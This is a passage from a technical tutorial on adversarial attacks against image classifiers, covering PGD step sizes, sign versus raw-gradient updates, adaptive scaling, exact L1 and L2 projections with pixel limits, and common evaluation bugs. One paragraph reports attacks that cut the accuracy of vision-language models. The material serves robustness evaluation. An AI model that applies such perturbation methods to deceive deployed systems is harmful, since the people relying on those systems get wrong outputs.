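The L-infinity attack reaches a corner of the square after two steps, with a rise of 0.45. The gradient there is (−1, 3), so a third step would move the first coordinate back to 0.04 and lower the rise to 0.42. A fourth would return it to 0.1, and the attack would keep alternating between these two points. It would never reach the best point of the square, (0.08, 0.1), where the rise is 0.46. With two or more steps, an attacker who keeps the best image gets 0.45, while one who returns the last image gets 0.45 after an even number of steps and 0.42 after an odd number.

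The L2 attack reaches the circle in its first iteration. The second iteration turns the perturbation by 27 degrees and shrinks its first coordinate from 0.08 to 0.045, even though the gradient entry for that coordinate is zero. After two iterations, the rise is close to 0.398, the largest possible in the disc.

### Whether the steps reach far enough

In T steps of size α, an L-infinity attack can move a coordinate by at most Tα. A coordinate that starts at zero perturbation must move by ε to reach either limit. With a random start, it may have to move by nearly 2ε, because it can begin close to the limit opposite the one it needs to reach.

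Attack settings differ widely between papers. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives distances as multiples of the radius.

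| Attack | Steps | Step size | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, short | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, long | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, short | 40 | 0.033 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, long | 100 | 0.033 | 3.33 |
| Durgule | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Stevinson and colleagues | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Tao and colleagues | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

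An attack with a distance below 2 can still be useful, since most coordinates start closer than that to the correct limit. But the short distance leaves a coordinate little room to change direction when its gradient entry changes sign.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than a single sign step of the full radius, and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The tests used cybersecurity classifiers on tabular data rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper claims that, at a radius of 0.033, repeated clipping keeps the perturbation from ever reaching the boundary. This can't be right, because clipping puts a coordinate that overshoots exactly on the boundary. A more likely cause is that, at the larger radius of 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of the distance. The paper recommends α = ε/T, which is just enough to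 reach the boundary if the attack starts at the original input and no gradient entry changes sign.

Restarts also help, by giving the attack several chances to reach a higher peak of the loss. The attacker runs it from several random points and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps to 89.3%. Twenty runs of 40 steps therefore lowered accuracy more than one run of 100 did, but they needed 800 gradients per image instead of 100.

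### Errors in the code and how they show

Most errors weaken the attack without causing a crash, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

Dividing by the gradient length of the whole batch is a common error in L2 attacks. If 100 images have equally long gradients, each then moves by only α/10 per step. With α = 0.1 and 20 steps, an image can move at most 0.2, too little to reach a radius of 0.5. When the lengths differ, the images that the network classifies most confidently hardly move. Signs of the error include robust accuracy that rises with the batch size and many perturbations that end well short of ε. Running the same images one at a time should give the same result as running them together.

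Another error is to keep the sign step after changing the projection from L-infinity to L2. A full sign vector has L2 length 55.4 on CIFAR-10, so a sign step of size 0.1 has length 5.5, eleven times the usual radius. The projection then shrinks the change in every coordinate to about 0.009, and each new step almost overwrites the earlier ones. For the four-coordinate gradient of the previous section, the sign direction also gains about a fifth less than the normalised gradient of the same L2 length. The symptom is a perturbation whose entries nearly all have the same magnitude, whereas a correct L2 attack makes larger changes to coordinates with larger gradient entries.

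Stating ε in the wrong units affects both attacks. Many classifiers first subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the attacker applies a radius of 8/255 to these normalised values, the real radius is only about 2/255, and robust accuracy comes out too high. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 has the opposite effect. A pixel with brightness 0.25 has a normalised value of roughly −0.9, and clipping raises it to 0, the average brightness. This changes the pixel's brightness by about 0.23, seven times the allowed 8/255. The attacker can detect either error by converting the attacked image back to brightness values and measuring its distance from the clean one. Durgule avoided the problem by using raw pixel values throughout. The attacker can also make the normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack handles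 only values from 0 to 1.

Gradients can also vanish through rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the probability of the true label rounds to exactly 1 once its score leads the others by about 17, and the part of the gradient that would lower this score is then zero. At leads of about 90 to 100, the remaining part is also too small to store, and since sign(0) = 0, neither attack moves. The loss stays flat from the first iteration, and the final image equals the starting point. It helps to count the images whose gradient is zero in every coordinate. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a difference between scores often restores the gradient, because this difference doesn't flatten out as the network becomes more confident.

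A flat loss curve late in an attack is normal and gives little information about how robust the network is. Durgule recorded 3,000 attacks on each network and found that adversarially trained networks (those trained on attacked images) had similar loss curves even when their robust accuracies were very different.

Running the attack with an L-infinity radius above 0.5 catches several of these errors. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so true robust accuracy at such a radius is at most 10%, and a higher measured figure means the attack is failing. An L2 radius of 28 permits the same change to CIFAR-10 images.

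### Does the L-infinity attack need the sign?

The sign of the gradient gives the best small step under an L-infinity limit, but a sequence of sign steps doesn't necessarily give the best final image. Mądry and colleagues gave a practical reason for using the sign, which is that it makes the step size easier to choose.

The sign of the gradient is already the best small step, so a convincing case against it has to come from attacks with several steps. Critics object that the sign discards the magnitudes of the gradient entries, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes several replacements. One is the Fast Gradient Non-sign Method, whose designers used a Taylor expansion to argue that the sign points in an inefficient direction.

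Yang and colleagues ran such a comparison with three update rules. The first was ordinary sign PGD. The second added a multiple of the raw gradient and clipped the result after every step. The third, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation that may exceed the limits. It clips a copy of this perturbation, computes the gradient at the clipped image and adds that gradient to the hidden perturbation.

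Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a coordinate's hidden value has reached 0.25. An update of −0.05 lowers the hidden value to 0.20, which is still above the limit, so the image doesn't change. With ordinary clipping, the coordinate would have been at 0.1 and would drop to 0.05. RGD therefore keeps a record of how far earlier updates moved a coordinate past the limit, while ordinary clipping discards the excess.

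All three attacks ran for seven steps, and the researchers tuned each attack's step size by trying a range of values. Sign PGD started from a random point and the other two from zero. The table shows the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255.

| Update rule | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Coordinates at the limit after 7 steps |
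|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped every step | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

The gap after one step is large partly because the starting points differed and the step sizes were tuned for seven steps. By the seventh step, the starting point hardly mattered, since sign PGD reached 43.2% from a random start and 43.3% from zero.

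Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 combinations of network and radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD gave a lower robust accuracy than sign PGD in 17 of them and the same in two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RGD's advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.36 percentage points, and the smallest difference is within the variation between repeated runs. Its largest advantage in any combination was 1.15 points. Raw gradients with clipping did worse than sign PGD in 15 combinations, by as much as 4.9 points, and slightly better in the other four.

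The paper explains why sign steps work well with a theorem about a small network, which gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step. The bound grows with the size of the change, and sign steps produce larger changes. But an upper bound doesn't show that a larger change raises the loss more. The measurements also don't fit the simple version of this explanation, since RGD left fewer coordinates at the perturbation limit than sign PGD and was still the stronger attack.

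The comparison also changes two things at once, because both raw-gradient rules drop the sign function and use one multiplier for all images, so images with small gradients move less. The researchers searched multipliers from 1 to about 30,000 for these rules, but sign steps only from 0.2ε to 2ε. Scaling each image's gradient to a fixed size would show how much of the difference comes from the sign function.

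More steps reduce the advantage of RGD. At a radius of 16/255, Yang and colleagues found that RGD's lead over sign PGD shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. They also tried RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step run of APGD, an attack that takes sign steps and adjusts their size as it runs. Across 11 networks, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points.

### Scaling each coordinate by its past gradients

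Tao and colleagues interpret sign PGD as a projected gradient method in which coordinate i has its own step size, α/|g_i|, since sign(g_i) = g_i/√(g_i²) for a nonzero entry. This step size depends only on the current gradient. Replacing g_i² with the average of the squared entries from all iterations so far gives AdaGrad, a well-known method for training models.

In the two-coordinate example, the gradient entries of the first coordinate were 4, 1 and −1. At the last entry, the sign step moves the coordinate by the full α, from 0.1 to 0.04. AdaGrad would multiply α by −1/√6 ≈ −0.41, because the average of the three squared entries is 6. It also divides the step at iteration t by √t, here √3, so the coordinate would move by only −0.014, to 0.086. The rise in loss would then be 0.459 instead of 0.42.

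The paper also combines this scaling with momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, and calls the resulting attack AdaMI. It proves that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave (curves downwards) throughout the allowed region, and justifies this assumption by the region's small size. However, Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks within such regions, and the loss dipped along the lines between them, which a concave loss would not do.

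Tao and colleagues ran every attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with radius ε = 8/255 and 10 steps of size α = ε/10. They mostly measured transfer, meaning how often an image computed on one network also fools another. They computed most images on an ordinary ResNet-34. Sign steps from a zero start fooled this network on 99.6% of images and AdaGrad on 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. On DenseNet-121, a network the attacker had not used, the rates were 24.9% for sign steps and 28.4% for AdaGrad. Sign PGD from a random start was slightly less successful on ResNet-34 than from zero, fooling it on 98.7% of images, possibly because ten steps of ε/10 can't fully offset a start in the wrong direction.

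Two other experiments allow a clearer comparison of the attacks on the networks they were computed on. When the attack targeted three ordinary networks together, AdaGrad raised the success rates from 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% to 94.2%, 88.0% and 83.5%. The other experiment used models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 47.3% before the attack, 20.9% after a momentum attack with sign steps and 18.5% after AdaMI. For PrismVLM, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 26.0% and 21.5%. In each case the step sizes also followed a different schedule, so the scaling may not explain all of the improvement.

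These gains are larger than most of those for RGD, but they were measured on ordinary networks, with a single small step size for the sign attack. Yang and colleagues tested robust networks with tuned step sizes and found that taking the sign weakened the attack only slightly. Sign steps therefore remain a reasonable default for measuring robust accuracy when the attack has enough steps of a suitable size. There is more reason to replace them when the attacker can run only a few steps or wants the images to transfer.

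Under L2, the normalised gradient keeps the relative magnitudes, but attackers can also adapt the scaling to past gradients. Sun did this with Adam, a relative of AdaGrad that also averages past gradients, and then normalised the result to length 1. In Sun's attacks on fluid models, the loss rose with less oscillation, especially when the solver's gradients were noisy.

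## Projecting back into the ball and the valid pixel range

A step often carries the perturbation out of the feasible set, and the projection replaces it with the nearest allowed one. As before, u is the perturbation after the step. With z for the perturbation after the projection, the attacker has to solve

minimise ‖z − u‖₂² over z, subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε and x + z ∈ [0,1]^d

Croce and Hein write "arg max" in their version of this problem, but they mean "arg min". They also use u for the whole image after the step, so their u − x is the u used here.

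The problem has exactly one solution because the feasible set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two different points in the set were both the nearest to u, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be nearer to u than either of them.

No coordinate of the solution z has the opposite sign to the same coordinate of u. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) proves this for the L1 ball by showing that setting an opposite-sign coordinate to zero would lower the norm and bring z closer to u. The same argument works for the other two norms and for the valid box, since leaving a coordinate of the image unchanged is always allowed. The attacker can therefore work with the sizes |u_i| and restore the signs at the end.

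### Each ball on its own

Clipping gives the nearest point of the L-infinity ball because that ball limits each coordinate separately.

Rescaling gives the nearest point of the L2 ball, because the triangle inequality gives ‖z − u‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ‖z‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ε, and the rescaled u reaches this bound. Maini and colleagues use one formula whether u starts inside or outside the ball:

z = ε u / max(ε, ‖u‖₂)

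For the L1 ball, the nearest point takes the same amount λ from every coordinate and stops at zero. This operation is called soft thresholding:

z_i = sign(u_i) max(|u_i| − λ, 0)

The amounts subtracted must be equal. Suppose a projection subtracted 0.5 from one coordinate and 0.2 from another, leaving both well above zero. Adding 0.1 back to the first and subtracting 0.1 more from the second would leave the L1 norm unchanged, but the squared distance to u would fall from 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the first result was not the nearest point. Coordinates smaller than λ can't be reduced by the full amount, so they become zero.

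Rescaling u by a common factor also brings it into the L1 ball, but not to the nearest point. For u = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and a radius of 0.6, soft thresholding gives (0.45, 0.15, 0), which is 0.50 from u. Rescaling gives (0.34, 0.21, 0.04), which is 0.54 from u.

### Finding the L1 threshold by sorting

The threshold λ has to make the remaining sizes add up to ε. If the attacker knows which coordinates stay above zero, λ is the sum of their original sizes minus ε, divided by their number. Duchi and colleagues find these coordinates by sorting all of them by size. This works because if a coordinate ends at zero, every smaller one does too, so the ones that stay above zero are always the largest.

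The method sorts the sizes from largest to smallest, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_d, and computes a candidate threshold for each possible number j of survivors:

λ_j = (μ₁ + … + μ_j − ε) / j

The correct j is the largest for which μ_j is above λ_j. In the example, keeping one coordinate gives a threshold of 0.2, and 0.8 is above it. Keeping two gives (1.3 − 0.6)/2 = 0.35, and 0.5 is above it. Keeping three gives (1.4 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.27, but the third size, 0.1, is below it. Two coordinates therefore stay nonzero, and λ is 0.35.

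The attacker then subtracts λ from the sizes in their original order. The last line of Maini and colleagues' pseudocode subtracts it from the sorted list instead. Code that followed this line literally would project (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) to (0.45, 0.15, 0), giving the largest change to the first coordinate, which should have none.

Sorting d numbers takes time proportional to d log d. Duchi and colleagues also give a method that avoids sorting and takes time proportional to d on average. It picks a coordinate at random and tests whether it survives. If it does, all larger coordinates survive too, and if it doesn't, all smaller ones are also ruled out. The method then repeats the test on the coordinates that are still undecided. In the example, picking 0.5 first shows that 0.8 and 0.5 both survive, because subtracting 0.5 from each leaves a total of 0.3, which is less than the radius of 0.6. One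 more test rules out 0.1.

A third version suits problems with millions of coordinates where each step changes only a few. It keeps the nonzero coordinates in a search tree, so a step that changes k of d coordinates takes time proportional to k log d. Duchi and colleagues built it for text classification with two million coordinates, of which a typical document uses about a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 coordinates, and computing the gradient normally takes far longer than any of these projections.

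### Adding the valid box

The valid box also limits each coordinate separately. Under L-infinity, the two limits together require

max(−ε, −x_i) ≤ z_i ≤ min(ε, 1 − x_i)

so the feasible set is itself a box, and clipping to this range is the exact projection. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that clipping first to the ball and then to the valid range gives the same result, as does the reverse order. Both ranges contain zero and therefore overlap, and clipping to two overlapping ranges one after the other is the same as clipping to their common part.

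Under an L1 or L2 limit, the more one coordinate changes, the less the others can change. Let a_i = |u_i| and m_i = |z_i|, and let b_i be the room of coordinate i, which is how far it can move in the direction of u_i before it reaches black or full brightness. This is 1 − x_i if u_i is positive and x_i if u_i is negative.

If clipping u to the valid box already brings its norm down to ε or less, the clipped point is the answer. Otherwise the attacker can replace the norm limit with a price λ on size, and solve

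minimise ½ Σ (m_i − a_i)² + λ N(m), subject to 0 ≤ m_i ≤ b_i

N(m) is the sum of the m_i for L1 and half the sum of their squares for L2. In both cases, the expression is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the attacker can minimise each term separately.

The L1 term is ½(m − a)² + λm, a parabola with its lowest point at a − λ. The L2 term is ½(m − a)² + ½λm², and its lowest point is at a/(1 + λ). If that lowest point falls outside the range from 0 to b, the best allowed value is the end of the range nearest to it. This gives

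L1: m_i = min(max(a_i − λ, 0), b_i)

L2: m_i = min(t a_i, b_i), with t = 1/(1 + λ)

As λ rises from zero, the norm of m falls continuously from its value above ε to zero, so some λ makes it exactly ε. The resulting m also solves the original problem. Any other allowed vector has a norm of at most ε, so its penalty is no larger than m's. If it were also nearer to u, its total would be lower than m's, which is impossible because m minimizes the total.

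These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions for this problem. The multiplier λ can't be negative, it is zero unless the norm constraint is active, and each coordinate is optimal for that value of λ.

The exact projection therefore soft-thresholds u for L1, or rescales it for L2, and then clips the result. The attacker chooses the threshold λ or the scale t so that the norm is ε after clipping. The two-stage shortcut, which projects onto the ball and then clips to the valid box, uses the same operations but makes the norm ε before clipping. An additional cap on each coordinate only changes b_i, which becomes the smaller of the room and the cap.

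### Two examples

For L1, take the image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the proposed perturbation u = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and a radius of 0.6. The three coordinates can increase by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 before reaching the maximum pixel value of 1.

Soft thresholding without the box gives (0.45, 0.15, 0), as before. Clipping then lowers the first coordinate to 0.1, so the final perturbation (0.1, 0.15, 0) has an L1 norm of only 0.25, although the budget is 0.6. The threshold was too high because it was based on a change of 0.8 in the first coordinate, where the box allows only 0.1. As a result, soft thresholding shrank the other two coordinates more than necessary.

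The exact projection holds the first coordinate at 0.1 and chooses λ so that 0.1 + (0.5 − λ) + (0.1 − λ) = 0.6. This gives λ = 0.05 and the perturbation (0.1, 0.45, 0.05), which has the maximum allowed L1 norm of 0.6.

For L2, take x = (0.9, 0.2), u = (0.8, 0.6) and a radius of 0.5. The length of u is 1, so rescaling halves it to (0.4, 0.3), and clipping leaves (0.1, 0.3), which has length 0.32. The exact projection has the same first coordinate, but its second is √(0.25 − 0.01) ≈ 0.49, which brings its length to 0.5. It multiplies u by t ≈ 0.82 instead of 0.5 before clipping.

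The attacker could also reverse the order of the shortcut, clipping to the valid box first and then projecting onto the ball. The table compares all three methods.

| Method | Result | Norm of the result | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, ball then box | (0.1, 0.15, 0) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| L1, box then ball | (0.067, 0.467, 0.067) | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| L1, exact | (0.1, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.70 |
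| L2, ball then box | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| L2, box then ball | (0.082, 0.493) | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| L2, exact | (0.1, 0.490) | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Every result in the table is feasible because both stages, in either order, only move coordinates towards the clean image. Liang and colleagues prove this for L2 and report that clipping first comes much closer to the exact projection in practice. When the clipped perturbation is still too large, clipping first always gives a final perturbation whose norm equals the budget. The result can still differ from the exact projection because the second stage also shrinks the coordinates at their limits, which the exact projection would leave unchanged.

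Repeating the shortcut does not bring the result closer to the exact projection, because the first pass ends at a feasible point and both stages leave feasible points unchanged.

### Computing the exact L2 factor

The attacker can find the L2 factor t by fixing coordinates one group at a time. *Path Finding I* (2013), a paper on linear programming, gives an exact method for a ball and a box that starts by ignoring the box and stops if the result happens to respect it. For the projection here, the procedure is:

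1. Rescale u to length ε.
2. Fix every coordinate that exceeds its room at the limit.
3. Subtract the squares of the fixed coordinates from ε², and rescale the remaining coordinates to use up what is left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no coordinate exceeds its room.

The factor t only grows from one round to the next, so a coordinate that has reached its limit stays there. In the L2 example, the first round gives (0.4, 0.3) and fixes the first coordinate at 0.1. The second round raises the other coordinate to 0.49, which is below its limit of 0.8, so the procedure ends.

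*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) addresses a slightly different problem. When noise of a chosen norm is added to an image, clipping makes the noise smaller than intended. The paper's algorithm computes the scaling factor that gives the noise the right norm after clipping, for any Lp norm, without a repeated search. When u is too large even after clipping, the L2 factor is the same t as in the exact projection. Under L1, scaling every coordinate by a common factor gives the right norm but not the nearest point. In the three-coordinate example, it would give (0.1, 0.417, 0.083), which is slightly farther from u than the exact answer and has no zeros.

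### Computing the exact L1 threshold

With the valid box, sorting by size alone no longer identifies the three groups of coordinates. Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, describe the groups for a given λ:

- A coordinate ends at zero if a_i ≤ λ.
- It ends at its limit if a_i − b_i ≥ λ, where a_i − b_i is how far it overshoots the valid range.
- Otherwise it shrinks by exactly λ.

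A coordinate therefore ends at zero if its proposed change is small enough, and stays at its limit if that change exceeds the available room by enough. For example, a coordinate with a proposed change of 0.3 and room of 0.05 overshoots by 0.25 and can end at its limit, while one with a change of 0.6 and room of 0.55 overshoots by only 0.05 and shrinks below its limit.

Croce and Hein find λ by following the total spending, Σ min(max(a_i − λ, 0), b_i), as λ rises from zero. This total falls in straight-line segments. Its slope changes only where a coordinate leaves its limit, at λ = a_i − b_i, or reaches zero, at λ = a_i. The algorithm in their proof has four steps:

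1. Compute the total at λ = 0. If it is at most ε, stop.
2. Sort the 2d values a_i − b_i and a_i from smallest to largest, and ignore those below zero.
3. Move up through the list while counting the coordinates that are currently shrinking. The total falls at a rate equal to this count.
4. When the total drops below ε, go back to the start of that segment and compute where the line crosses ε.

In the three-coordinate example, the total starts at 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. The second and third coordinates begin shrinking immediately, so the total falls twice as fast as λ rises. The third coordinate reaches zero at λ = 0.1, where the total would be 0.5. This is below the radius of 0.6, so the total reaches the radius earlier, at λ = (0.7 − 0.6)/2 = 0.05.

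Croce and Hein's pseudocode does not match this proof. It starts at λ = 0 but sorts the values from largest to smallest, and it raises the count where it should lower it. It still gives the right answer in the example above because the crossing lies in the first segment. With a radius of 0.4, it would return λ = 0.15 and the perturbation (0.1, 0.35, 0), which has L1 norm 0.45 and so lies outside the ball. The correct threshold is 0.2, which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0).

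Sorting dominates the running time, which is proportional to d log d, as it is when projecting onto the L1 ball alone by sorting. For CIFAR-10, the list to sort has 6,144 entries. Croce and Hein report that their attack with the exact projection took 27 seconds for 100 iterations on 1,000 images, while SLIDE, the older L1 attack of Tramèr and Boneh, took about 25 seconds. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the exact projection adds little to the running time.

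Shirian and colleagues use bisection instead of sorting. λ lies between 0 and the largest |u_i|, because at the upper end every coordinate is zero. They compute the total at the midpoint, keep the half in which the total crosses ε, and repeat this 32 times. An interval of length 1 narrows to about 0.0000000002. Even if all 3,072 coordinates were shrinking, the error in the total would be below 0.000001. Using the upper end of the final interval keeps the total from exceeding ε, apart from rounding.

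Bisection needs no sorting and takes the same number of rounds for every image, which makes it easy to run on a whole batch. *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models* (2016) uses it for the related problem of projecting onto the intersection of an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball. The running time is proportional to d times the logarithm of the ratio of the largest entry to the tolerated error.

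Before running any attacks, Shirian and colleagues checked on random inputs that their code's results satisfied all the limits and that it returned feasible perturbations unchanged. The shortcut would pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that a projection is exact. A sharper test is to check that |u_i| − |z_i| is the same for every coordinate that is neither at zero nor at a limit. If this shared difference is above zero, the L1 norm of z should also be exactly ε.

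The exact L1 projection was known before attackers adopted it. Das Gupta and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2010 whose worst-case running time is proportional to d. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a 2019 paper on attacking several networks at once, also derived the form of the solution. Croce and Hein learned of the 2019 paper only after a conference had accepted their own. They added an algorithm with a bound on its running time and showed how the shortcut affects an attack.

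### What the shortcut gives up

The problem with the shortcut, which Croce and Hein state as a lemma, is that for any u it ends no farther from the clean image in L1 distance than the exact L1 projection does.

A slightly stronger result is that every coordinate of the exact projection is at least as large as in the shortcut's. At the shortcut's threshold, the total is ε before clipping and so at most ε after it. The clipped total falls as λ rises, so the exact threshold can't be higher than the shortcut's. The exact projection therefore subtracts no more from any coordinate than the shortcut does. The same argument works for L2, with the factor t in place of the threshold.

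The difference is strict when three conditions hold:

- The proposed perturbation u lies outside the L1 ball.
- The projection onto the ball leaves the valid box, so clipping removes something.
- Either the exact projection spends the full ε, or u changes at least one coordinate without pushing it out of the valid range.

The third condition excludes cases where there is nothing to redistribute. If the step in the L1 example had changed only the first coordinate, with u = (0.8, 0, 0), both methods would return (0.1, 0, 0).

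Croce and Hein write that the shortcut "hides" parts of the feasible set. The shortcut can still produce every feasible image, because it leaves a feasible u unchanged. But an attack that takes long steps nearly always lands outside the set, and the shortcut then tends to move the point into the set's interior.

In an extreme case, clipping after the L1 projection leaves most of the budget unused. Suppose the radius is 12 and the current perturbation changes 1,200 coordinates by 0.01 each, which uses the whole budget. The next step adds 12 to one other coordinate, which is at mid-grey and can change by only 0.5 before leaving the valid pixel range. The L1 projection alone keeps almost all of this new change and reduces each of the other 1,200 to less than 0.00001. Clipping then cuts the new change to 0.5, so the total is only 0.51. The exact projection also gives the new coordinate 0.5, but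 it reduces the others only to about 0.0096 each, so the total stays at 12.

Croce and Hein measured this effect in a simulation. They drew the clean image at random from the valid box and projected random noise onto the feasible set to get a starting point. From there, they took a step in k coordinates with L1 norm equal to the radius, and applied each projection to the result. They repeated this 100 times for each k. When the step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the shortcut ended far inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface.

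The number of changed coordinates matters because it determines how far each one moves. At a radius of 12, a step of size 12 in 31 coordinates moves each by 0.39. If brightness is uniformly distributed, 39% of these coordinates have less room than that, even before counting earlier changes. The same step in 600 coordinates moves each by only 0.02, so few of them reach a limit. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10, which is in the range where the shortcut works badly. But its steps are only about a quarter of the radius, so a single SLIDE step probably loses less than the simulated steps do.

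### Whether later steps repair the loss

Under L2, later steps recover most of the perturbation length lost by rescaling and then clipping. Suppose the gradient stays constant and half of its squared length belongs to coordinates that are already at their limits. With a radius of 0.5 and steps of 0.125, the perturbation settles at a length of 0.494, about 1% below the radius. Each step adds a little to the coordinates at their limits and clipping removes it, while the other coordinates soon grow until they account for almost the full radius. This suggests that rescaling and then clipping is usually good enough for L2 attacks with many small steps, although a careful evaluation can use the exact projection with little extra computation.

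Under L1, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range can leave part of the budget unused at every iteration. Suppose an attack with a radius of 12 has changed 100 coordinates and used its full budget. Ten of the coordinates are at their limits, and every further step of size 3 goes into those ten. The projection has to remove 3 from the total, so it shrinks each of the 100 changes by 0.03. Clipping then returns the ten coordinates to their limits, but the other 90 have lost 2.7 between them. The total falls to 9.3 after one iteration and then settles near 9, leaving a quarter of the budget unused. An exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range would leave the perturbation unchanged and keep the total at 12.

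Choosing only coordinates that still have room to move avoids this problem. Maini and colleagues do this, and Shirian and colleagues report that the released version of SLIDE also excludes coordinates at their limits. The shortcut still wastes budget in these attacks when a step is larger than the room left.

### Exact and two-stage projection in real attacks

The exact projection keeps larger changes, but this does not guarantee a higher loss. If every coordinate of u still has the same sign as its gradient entry, keeping more of each change can only raise the linear approximation of the loss. If some gradient entries have changed sign since the earlier steps, keeping more of the change in those coordinates lowers the approximation. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

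Croce and Hein ran four L1 attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 iterations each, once with the exact projection and once with the shortcut. The attacks were SLIDE, the L1 attack of Maini and colleagues, and two versions of Croce and Hein's l1-APGD, which adapts its step size and the number of coordinates it changes. They attacked two networks, one trained against L1 attacks and one against L2 attacks. The exact projection gave higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost all cases, and the difference was larger on the network trained against L2 attacks.

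Changing the projection improved the two older attacks only slightly but improved l1-APGD much more, possibly because l1-APGD starts with steps as large as the ball's radius, so its proposed perturbations lie farther outside the feasible set. The older attacks also avoid coordinates at their limits, which may have reduced how much the less effective projection weakened them. l1-APGD was considerably stronger than both older attacks with either projection, so the projection explains only part of its advantage.

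The comparison changes only the projection, so it is good evidence that the exact version helps. But it covers just two networks and one dataset, and the size of the benefit could differ elsewhere.

Croce and Hein found the same problem in Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Its L-infinity and L2 versions create a perturbation on the surface of the ball and then clip it to the valid box, but Croce and Hein report that this worked poorly for L1. Their L1 version makes each candidate three times larger and then projects it exactly onto the feasible set, which produced sparser perturbations and a more effective attack. Because this version changes both the scaling and the projection, the result doesn't show how much the exact projection contributed.

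## Why the plain L1 step fails

The steepest L1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, so 100 iterations can change at most 100 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. CleverHans, a library of attack code, raises an error if a user requests PGD with this step and points to an attack that changes several coordinates at once.

A limit of 100 coordinates would not matter much if the attack chose the right ones. In experiments by Shirian and colleagues, successful L1 perturbations were about as concentrated as an equal change to 37 coordinates. But the attacker doesn't know in advance which coordinates to change, and the attack can change only one per gradient computation.

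A single coordinate can also use only a small part of the budget. At a radius of 12, each coordinate can move by at most 1, and by 0.5 on average if brightness is uniformly distributed. The attack therefore needs about 25 gradients to use the whole budget, even if every step moves a coordinate as far as it can go. With steps of 0.1, it needs at least 120. An L-infinity or L2 attack can reach the edge of its ball with one gradient.

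The plain L1 attack is also slow to undo mistakes. When several gradient entries change sign, an L-infinity attack moves all of those coordinates back in the same iteration, while the plain L1 attack moves back only one. Once the perturbation reaches the L1 limit, the projection shrinks the other changes too, but by the same amount whether they help or hurt the attack.

### How the attack gets stuck

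The attack may not even reach 100 coordinates, because it can get stuck choosing the same coordinate while clipping cancels every step.

The loop can start in the first iteration. Tramèr and Boneh note that most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and such pixels can move in only one direction. If the largest gradient entry points the other way and the attack starts from a zero perturbation, the perturbation stays at zero throughout. The classifier then looks as accurate under attack as it is on clean images. A random start may only delay the problem, because the attack can push the coordinate back to its limit and get stuck there.

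Maini et al. and Tramèr & Boneh both prevent the loop by ignoring any coordinate that is at a limit and whose gradient entry points past it.

For example, take the image x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) with a radius of 1, and suppose the gradient is (4, −2, 1, 0.5) everywhere. The plain attack moves the first coordinate by 0.1, to full brightness, and then repeats that choice forever. Its linear gain stays at 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. With blocked coordinates removed, steps of 0.5 and the exact projection, the attack proceeds as follows:

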